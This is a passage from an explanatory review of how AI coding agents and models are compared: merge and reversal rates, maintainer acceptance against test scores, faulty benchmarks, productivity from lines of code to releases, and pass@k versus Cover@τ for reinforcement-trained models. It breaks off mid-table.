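Pinna and colleagues compare agents by type of task. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. New features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, and bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's. The ranking of the agents also changed with the task. Codex had the highest acceptance rate for bug fixes, 83.0% against Devin's 45.6%, but Devin did better on tests, with 64.7% against Codex's 59.6%. Claude Code led on documentation and new features, though it had only 139 pull requests in total. Of 64 comparisons between two agents on one type of task, six remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

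By a rough calculation from the published figures, differences in task type could explain at most about 7 of the 16 percentage points between Codex's and Devin's acceptance rates, and probably fewer. If every agent had the average acceptance rate on each type of task, the five agents' task mixes would give overall rates between about 66% and 73%. The actual rates run from 61.6% to 77.9%. However, the categories are broad enough that a one-line bug fix and a week-long one count as the same type of task, and people may give some agents harder work within each category.

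Timing explains some of the remaining difference. AIDev covers Devin for 32 weeks and Copilot for 11, and Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to about 80% over its 32 weeks. In the 11 weeks when the data covers all five agents, Devin and Copilot both have a rate of 68.0%. Codex and Claude Code rank above Devin in all of these comparisons, but the positions of Cursor and Copilot depend on which pull requests the researchers include.

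### Bugs and reversals after the merge

A merged change can still be faulty. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for bugs introduced by 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, matched by project and period. They used an algorithm that finds bug-fixing commits (recorded changes to the code) and traces the repaired lines back to the commits that introduced those lines. Agents' pull requests had a slightly lower rate of bug-inducing commits in all four quarters of the agents' activity. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter and negligible in size.

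The algorithm is unreliable. In an earlier test, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of the commits that had. Such errors tend to make two groups look more alike than they are.

Xia and Miller (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, using a different method and newer data. They followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified the later commits that changed or removed them. Agents' lines and people's lines needed maintenance at similar overall rates, but agents' lines needed corrective maintenance at a 46% higher rate. This difference was larger in projects that merged more changes without review. That is a reason to doubt merge rates in particular, since a project that skips review will have a high merge rate and may also let in more faults.

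*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) ranks the agents by what happened after the merge, which neither of the other studies does. It measures the share of merged changes that somebody reverted (undid) within 90 days, for pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 10.5% for Claude Code, 11.4% for Cursor, 12.5% for Copilot and 14.5% for Devin, compared with 11.5% for people. Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Ranking the agents from lowest reversal rate to highest gives nearly the same order as ranking them by merge rate in the Python data (a tau of 0.8). The two quality measures therefore support each other, although an agent with easier tasks would do well on both.

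Other measures of quality are less consistent. In the same study, 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests contained at least one pattern associated with security flaws, about twice the human rate and the highest of any agent. Yet Claude Code's changes needed the fewest follow-up commits per changed line. Both results may reflect the size of its pull requests, which changed a median of 495 lines, compared with medians of 61 to 96 for the other agents. A larger change has more room for a flaw, and dividing follow-up commits by more lines gives a lower rate. The count of submissions also ignores size, so a 500-line change counts the same as a 60-line one.

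Newer figures from Greptile (2026), a company that sells AI code review, rank the four agents they include in the same order. Its April 2026 update reports 1.19 reversals per 1,000 merged pull requests for Codex, 1.80 for Claude Code, 3.41 for Cursor and 3.50 for Devin, compared with 2.72 for people. These rates are far lower than Kraishan's, so the two sources must count reversals differently, and only the order is worth comparing.

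### How the counts changed in 2026

The ranking by submissions is now very different, with Claude Code moving from last in the Python data to first. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* tracks public pull requests that carry a mark of an agent's involvement. Between 11 May and 31 October 2026, its weekday averages were 93,703 for Claude Code, 28,566 for Codex, 10,674 for Cursor, 2,687 for Copilot and 1,357 for Devin. The first three figures are estimates.

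Amplifying doesn't report merge rates, but ranking the agents by its counts gives the same order as the project-adjusted merge rates from 2025. Tau with those merge rates was −0.4 for the early counts and is 1 for Amplifying's. Developers may have moved to the agents whose work they had found acceptable. If so, the early counts were a poor guide to quality because adoption took time. But prices and new models also affect which agents people use, and Amplifying covers all public projects, not only popular Python ones. Five agents are too few to separate these explanations.

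Part of the change may come from how people identify an agent's work. On 1 October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison searched GitHub for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" and found 146,000 pull requests, 84.2% of them merged. LogicStar credits Claude Code with only 17,009, even though its total for Codex is higher than Willison's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched for a different mark, a line naming Claude as co-author. If their method missed the same proportion of Claude Code's work as LogicStar's did, Claude Code would actually rank second by submissions in the Python data instead of last, and tau with the unadjusted merge rate would be 0.6 instead of 0. The submission counts are therefore about as uncertain as the merge rates.

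### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Benchmarks avoid many of these problems by giving every model the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests the model has not seen. The score measures quality, but the tests cover only part of what a maintainer would look at.

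In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how many of these solutions maintainers would accept. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

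METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their objections to AI patches probably reflect differences in taste or changes in standards. METR corrected for this by dividing acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get a score of 50%.

After this correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the original problem. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which the tests could not measure.

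It is harder to tell whether this changes the ranking of models. METR's appendix converts both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half of the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
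| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when judged by tests but ties with the oldest model when judged by maintainers. The two rankings put three of the ten pairs of models in opposite orders: GPT-5 and Opus 4, GPT-5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet. With the one tie, Kendall's tau is 0.3.

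These reversals are weak evidence. METR warns that the time horizons are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and the estimates require extrapolation. The reversal between Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet seems to depend on how the time horizons are calculated, since METR describes Opus 4's share of accepted patches as slightly higher. GPT-5's fall is more believable because it fits the maintainers' complaints about its code, but GPT-5 led Opus 4 on the tests by only one passing patch, 61 to 60.

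METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults that maintainers found in code that passed the tests, and it does not claim that the models are unable to satisfy a maintainer. The models had one attempt at each problem and received no comments, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after review. Style faults are often the quickest to correct, so a round of comments might well help GPT-5 more than the other models. The maintainers reviewed solutions to old problems from three projects, without the automated checks they normally use. They were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

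The evidence on trends is weaker still. Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations have followed it.

### Faults in the tests

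Some of the tests are wrong. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although three software developers had checked every problem before its release. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer gave a meaningful signal, partly because models had seen the problems or their solutions in training (contamination). It recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation.

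OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention, while others check too little and accept incomplete solutions. An automated screening flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents under human supervision then examined those tasks and judged 200 broken, while human engineers put the number at 249.

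The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of the tasks, so they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. On those tasks, a pass may mean that a weak test missed an error, or that the model guessed or remembered what a strict test required. Such faults matter most when models have similar scores. In METR's sample, 60 patches from Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests, so a few faulty tests could change their order.

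## From lines of code to software that people use

After a pull request is merged, somebody still has to combine the change with others, publish a new version and attract users. An AI tool can speed up some of these steps far more than others, so its measured benefit depends on which step a researcher counts. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to count output at six stages: lines of code changed, files changed, commits, pull requests, projects worked on, and releases (published, numbered versions of a project).

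Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of coding tools in a working paper released in May 2026 without peer review. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and the data on it come from GitHub Copilot in 2022. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit and run code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as Codex when it runs remotely, take a task and return a finished pull request. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied part of the usage data.

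### Comparing adopters with developers a year earlier

Developers often adopt a tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so comparing their output before and after adoption would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had a similar number of commits beforehand, and submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier.

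The control group comes from the earlier year because by 2025 many developers were using AI without leaving a trace on GitHub, and a control group from that year would have included some of them. The remaining non-users might also have been less active developers. But other changes between the two years could affect the estimates, although adopters and controls followed similar trends before adoption.

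The study's main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation has faded. The study divides each developer's weekly output by their own average over the 11 weeks before adoption, so every developer counts equally, however much they produce. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although their combined output rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, so total commits rose by less than the average gain suggests.

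### From 741% more lines to 20% more releases

| Tool adopted | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | – |
| All three together | 1,630% | 290% | 180% | 150% | 50% | 30% |
| Docker (not an AI tool) | 183% | 68% | 23% | 22% | 4% | 12% |

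A company that counted lines of code would conclude that interactive agents multiply a developer's output by eight, while one that counted releases would see a gain of a fifth. AI tools tend to write wordier code, which inflates line counts but can't explain why releases rose so much less than pull requests.

The figures for all three generations are the sums of the separate effects, so they don't describe any actual group of developers. Autonomous agents add 34 percentage points to the gain in commits but nothing to the gain in releases, because they can't publish releases. Without them the gap is still large, with gains of 145% in commits and 30% in releases.

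The release figures also cover fewer people. A percentage change from zero is undefined, so the study leaves out developers who published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, and only about 12% of agent adopters remain. This excludes developers whose first release came after they adopted an agent. The figures also count every release equally, however many improvements it contains. The true gain in published software could therefore be larger than 20%.

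To check whether their method would find gains where none existed, Demirer and colleagues applied it to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. Adopters of both became much more active for a few weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, the gain in commits was 14% for GitHub Pro, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 23% for Docker. Because Docker may make developers more productive, the researchers treat its effect as an upper limit on the method's error, far below the 109% gain from interactive agents.

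The check is less reassuring about autocomplete, because Docker's adopters had larger gains than autocomplete's in files, pull requests and releases, and a gain in lines that was nearly as large. Gains therefore also shrink steeply from lines to releases for a tool without AI. Perhaps people adopt any new tool when they start a large piece of work, which adds many lines at once but few releases.

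### Tools that change places

The estimates for individual tools provide a rank reversal. These are the gains in developers' own output after they adopted each tool, excluding pull requests that an autonomous agent wrote:

| Tool adopted | Lines | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 981% | 199% | 146% | 29% |
| Codex | 793% | 94% | 62% | 0% |
| Copilot's autonomous agent | 640% | 83% | 67% | 38% |
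| Copilot's interactive agent | 471% | 43% | 21% | 1% |

Kendall's tau between the gains in lines and the gains in releases is 0, because three of the six pairs of tools rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Only one of these reversals is convincing. Codex's adopters gained more in lines and commits than the adopters of Copilot's autonomous agent, but their releases didn't increase (standard error 4.3 percentage points). The other two reversals depend on differences that could easily be due to chance.

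Even the convincing reversal may be due more to differences between the users than between the tools. Developers chose which agent to adopt, and those who chose Codex were less active beforehand. Demirer and colleagues warn that their method can't separate the effect of a better tool from the effect of a different group of adopters.

### Weak links

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with an economic idea that they trace to Michael Kremer (1993) and Charles Jones (2011). When every task in a production process is essential, the least productive task limits the output of the whole process. Faster coding then does little to increase releases unless reviewing, testing and publishing also get faster.

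How strict this limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which a producer uses two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and infinite for two brands of identical screws. Below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one holds output back. (The same number matters in arguments about how far AI could speed up AI research.)

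In the model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with effort at the current stage, which may come from people or AI. Suppose the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A while effort at the current stage stays the same. The current stage's output then grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when the earlier stage supplies 1% more. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows. In that case the gain cannot exceed (1 − θ)^(1/ρ), however much the earlier stage produces.

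Suppose a release takes a developer ten days, five for writing code and five for reviewing and testing it. If AI made writing the code instantaneous, each release would still take five days, so the developer could at most double the number of releases, a gain of 100%. The formula gives the same answer when θ and σ are both 0.5. If θ stays at 0.5, the maximum gain is 26% when σ is 0.25 and 700% when σ is 0.75.

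### Why unlimited code gives few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues chose the values of θ and σ that best reproduce the results for autocomplete, which directly helps only with writing code. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. That makes ρ equal to −3, and the growth factor at each stage becomes

G = (0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles, A is 2 and the number of files rises by 43%. If code is unlimited, the first term vanishes and the number of files rises by 59%. The growth factor for files then becomes A for commits, and so on up to releases. Working through the five stages gives these gains:

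| Increase in lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 43% | 25% | 17% | 11% | 8.1% |
| 3.3 times (as with autocomplete) | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9.1% |
| 10 times | 59% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 9.4% |
| Unlimited | 59% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Measured for autocomplete | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10.2% |

Doubling the amount of code produces most of the possible gain in releases. Measured by lines of code, a tool that wrote ten times as much would rank far above one that wrote twice as much, but their releases would differ by just over one percentage point.

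The measured gain from interactive agents is 20%, about twice the model's maximum of 9.5% for a tool that only writes code. Under the model, these agents must also help at later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a pull request. Autonomous agents increase pull requests more than commits, which also suggests a direct effect at a later stage. The 9.5% limit is therefore not a forecast for AI in general, because each stage that AI takes over removes a constraint. A small improvement in testing or publishing could increase releases more than a large improvement in writing code.

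The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate. The researchers fitted two numbers to five results, assumed that both numbers are the same at every stage, and used only autocomplete, whose effects look much like Docker's. The model also holds effort at later stages fixed, although developers who save time writing code can spend it on reviewing. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and don't claim to have identified how software production works. The evidence that gains from interactive agents shrink on the way to releases is much stronger than the evidence for this number.

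If the explanation is right, companies should spend some of the time they save on the final stages of the process. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer tells Eastwood that companies should do this, and that extra people could help merge, release and maintain software.

### More apps with the same total use

A published release may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces. They excluded those from large platform owners such as Apple and Google, whose programs often come pre-installed.

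Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play had been falling for years, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, though that growth began before coding agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

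Total use didn't grow with the number of apps. The researchers added up the use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and by installations on Google Play and Chrome. They had no such measure for SourceForge. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals stayed roughly level on Apple's store and Google Play and continued to fall on Chrome.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The additional apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to publish something that nobody has tested, polished or adapted to what people want. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but hard to find, since search rankings and people's attention don't expand with the number of apps. Discovery also takes time, and the data include barely a year of apps from the coding-agent period. Both explanations predict more apps with little additional use, so these totals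 can't show whether the additional apps are worse.

New apps could also benefit people without raising total use, if users switch to apps that suit them better. The researchers reject this possibility because a growing share of new apps has almost no users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. On Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

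This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of apps that attract users can rise even as their share falls. The share of Apple's new apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number that reached ten still rose if monthly releases grew by more than half. Ratings and downloads are also poor measures of value to users, because an app that helps 50 people with a rare disease would hardly affect the totals.

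### Agents in projects that already used AI

The gain also depends on what a project used before. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied whole projects instead of individual developers. They tracked open-source projects before and after their first pull request from a coding agent, and compared them with similar projects that had not yet adopted one. They found no trace of earlier AI tools in 401 of the adopting projects, while 117 had already used AI assistants built into code editors.

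Besides output, they automatically measured the code's static-analysis warnings, which mark possible faults that software can detect without running the program, and its cognitive complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow.

| Average change after adoption | No earlier AI tools | Earlier AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
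| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

In projects new to AI, adoption looks good when measured by commits or lines of code, but bad when measured by code complexity. In projects that already used AI, output barely changed on average, but the code still became more complex. The analysis accounts for the size of the codebase, so growth alone shouldn't explain the added complexity.

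The difference between the two groups is uncertain. The estimate for commits in the projects with earlier AI tools ranges from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. These projects were also more popular and had more pull requests, so they may have gained less because changes to a busy project need more coordination. Complexity in this group was already unusually high two months before adoption, which suggests that agents didn't cause all of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge such early differences as a weakness of the study.

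### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer set engineers an explicit target of doubling their monthly merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

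AI probably caused only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. They attribute a rise of about 46% to AI at the usage level of April 2026. Their estimates of the average effect since adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

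A public target of this kind invites people to inflate the count, as Goodhart's law warns. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found little:

- Output rose when individual developers began using AI and kept rising as they used it more, with little change at the announcement.
- Developers didn't split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.
- Bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance.
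- Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks make deliberate inflation unlikely, but they don't reveal how useful the additional code was.

The available measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by about as much, so they seem to have been busier in general. This is evidence that quantity can double without a measured fall in quality.

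The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. If those rates apply to the monthly averages, the company merged about 80% of the additional pull requests, and the number of unmerged requests rose from about 2 to nearly 7 per developer per month. An 80% merge rate is still good for additional output, and the fall matters mainly if reviewers spend a lot of time on rejected work.

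A more serious problem is that the review process changed. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Merges therefore involved less human checking in 2026 than in 2024, so a steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality.

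In the weak-link model, the company automated part of the stage that was holding it back. If the automated reviewers catch what people used to catch, this is a real gain. If they don't, the damage may appear only later, because tracking reversals and quick fixes doesn't reveal hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. Agarwal and colleagues found increases in complexity that the company's measures would not have detected, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

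Other organisations haven't reduced human review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed stayed at about 80% for those without signs of AI use, and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific users account for much of it.

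## One reliable attempt or many attempts

The models in METR's study of code patches had one attempt at each problem. A user who can recognise a good answer might instead ask for a hundred and keep one that works, and the best model for one attempt isn't always the best for a hundred. Researchers usually measure success over several attempts with pass@k, the average chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If there are T problems, and a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each independent attempt, then

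pass@k = (1/T) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

where the sum runs over all the problems. At k = 1 this is the model's ordinary accuracy. As k grows, reliability matters less, and the score approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving.

Suppose model A solves every problem with probability 0.1, while model B solves 40% of problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

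| Attempts (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

B leads with up to four attempts, and A leads with five or more. On any single problem, the model with the higher chance of success per attempt stays ahead however many attempts both models get. The order can change only when results are averaged over several problems and each model is better on some of them. Five attempts use about five times as much computing as one, so on a fixed computing budget each attempt would get less.

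### Estimating pass@k

Nobody can observe p_i directly, so researchers take n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then estimate the problem's pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, and 56 contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 straight into the formula for pass@k gives 0.67, and this shortcut is too low on average.

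Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Any k of the n attempts are k independent attempts, so the chance that such a group contains a correct one is exactly pass@k, and averaging over all the groups doesn't change that. They also show that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k, so an unbiased score at k = 256 requires at least 256 attempts per problem.

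A developer can also choose which k to train for. Walder and Karkhanis trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B for different values of k and tested them on a set of maths problems. With one attempt, the version trained for k = 1 scored 22.2% and the version trained for k = 8 scored 20.7%. With 16 attempts the order reversed, and the k = 1 version scored 42.6% while the k = 8 version scored 48.4%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed the same reversal.

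### Trained models and their base models

The best-known reversal of this kind involves reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes successful kinds of answer more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the base models they started from on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but does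 not add new ones.

Their own comparison of six training algorithms, all starting from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, gives a less clear picture. These are percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
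| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

With 256 attempts, the base model almost closes its large deficit, but it beats only three of the six trained models on Omni-MATH and none on MATH500. Kendall's tau between the two Omni-MATH columns is 0.38. The claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore too strong. However, between steps 150 and 450 of GRPO training, the Omni-MATH score rose from 25.1% to 28.3% at k = 1 but fell from 68.3% to 63.9% at k = 256.

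Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve at all. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not. Training on solutions written by a stronger model (distillation) instead raised the score at every k.

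Some reported crossovers may come from how researchers run the test. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) notes that base models tend to write longer, less disciplined answers, so a limit on answer length cuts off more of theirs. At the tightest of three limits, 30.6% of one base model's answers were incomplete. Such a limit can create or hide a crossover. The paper also recommends comparing the two models problem by problem, because a claim of a crossover concerns their difference on the same problems.

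### Problems lost and gained in training

Two models with similar totals may solve different problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that training with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%, a small net change. In the lists from Yue and colleagues, by contrast, training added almost no newly solved problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards the better ones. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, so the comparison provides almost no signal. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model and may eliminate the rare solution before GRPO reinforces it.

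Zhou tested a remedy that keeps the model close to its base version on any problem it failed in all eight trial attempts. On Omni-MATH, this raised the score from 25.1% to 29.0% at k = 1 and from 68.3% to 73.0% at k = 256, where the base model scored 69.1%. These results need independent confirmation. Zhou's scores for the base model and plain GRPO are almost identical to those of Yue and colleagues, so they hardly count as a separate replication. The paper also reports 654 losses among rarely solved problems but only 201 among all problems, which is impossible if both counts refer to the same set.

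*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a more general explanation, that training changes how often a model uses each of the strategies that many problems share. When different problems need different strategies, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. This forces a crossover only if the chance of success falls on the hardest problems, because those determine the score at large k.

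In other cases training widens coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 maths problems. Its scores at k = 1,024 fell on most maths benchmarks. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, its score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% at k = 1 and from 34% to 51% at k = 1,024. Training Gemma 3 12B on the same problems raised its BoxNet score at k = 1,024 but lowered it at k = 1. Coverage on a programming benchmark moved in opposite directions depending on whether the training data contained only maths problems or programming problems as well.

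Cheng and colleagues then compared the methods that Qwen used before and after training, with 16 answers per question. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that none of the base model's 16 had used. Those methods weren't necessarily new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

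*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that during ordinary training, models became able to solve some problems that the base model could not, even though such training tends to lower overall pass@256. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. So a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities, and its size depends partly on which problems developers train on.

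A high score at large k also doesn't reliably predict how well a model will perform after further training. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same reinforcement learning to a base model and to a version of it that had first learned from a stronger model. Before this training, the base model scored 80.4% and the other version 80.0% at k = 64 on 1,024 questions from the training pool. Afterwards, the base model averaged 51.9% on eight benchmarks with one attempt, while the other version averaged 59.2%.

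### Cover@τ

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a score with an explicit standard of reliability. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts:

Cover@τ = (number of problems with p_i ≥ τ)/T

In the example, model A has a Cover@τ of 1 up to τ = 0.1 and 0 above that. Model B has 0.4 up to τ = 0.9 and 0 above. A low τ measures how many problems a model can sometimes solve, and a high τ how many it solves dependably. (METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability use thresholds in a similar way.)

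Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

To see why, take one problem with success probability p. The weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) is the derivative of 1 − (1 − τ)^k, so integrating it from 0 to p gives 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the problem's pass@k. The problem meets exactly the thresholds from 0 to p, so averaging over all problems multiplies the weight at each τ by the share of problems that meet that threshold, which is Cover@τ.

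At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve, which is 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B. At k = 5, thresholds below 0.1 have 41% of the weight, and at k = 50 they have 99.5%. A score at k = 50 therefore barely depends on whether a model solves a problem 20% or 90% of the time.

If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, changing k can't reverse their ranking. The weights in the formula are never negative, so the first model's pass@k is at least as high for every k. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can match or beat another's pass@k at every k and still solve fewer problems reliably. Dragoi and colleagues compare a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never the rest. The two models tie at k = 1 and the first leads at every larger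 k, but its Cover@0.8 is 0 and the other's is 0.5.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five algorithms and tested the resulting models on two sets of problems that differed from the training problems. One was an integration task from the Reasoning Gym collection, and the other combined five maths tasks from the OMEGA benchmark.

| Model | Reasoning Gym, pass@1 | Reasoning Gym, Cover@0.8 | OMEGA, pass@1 | OMEGA, Cover@0.8 |
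|---|---|---|---|---|
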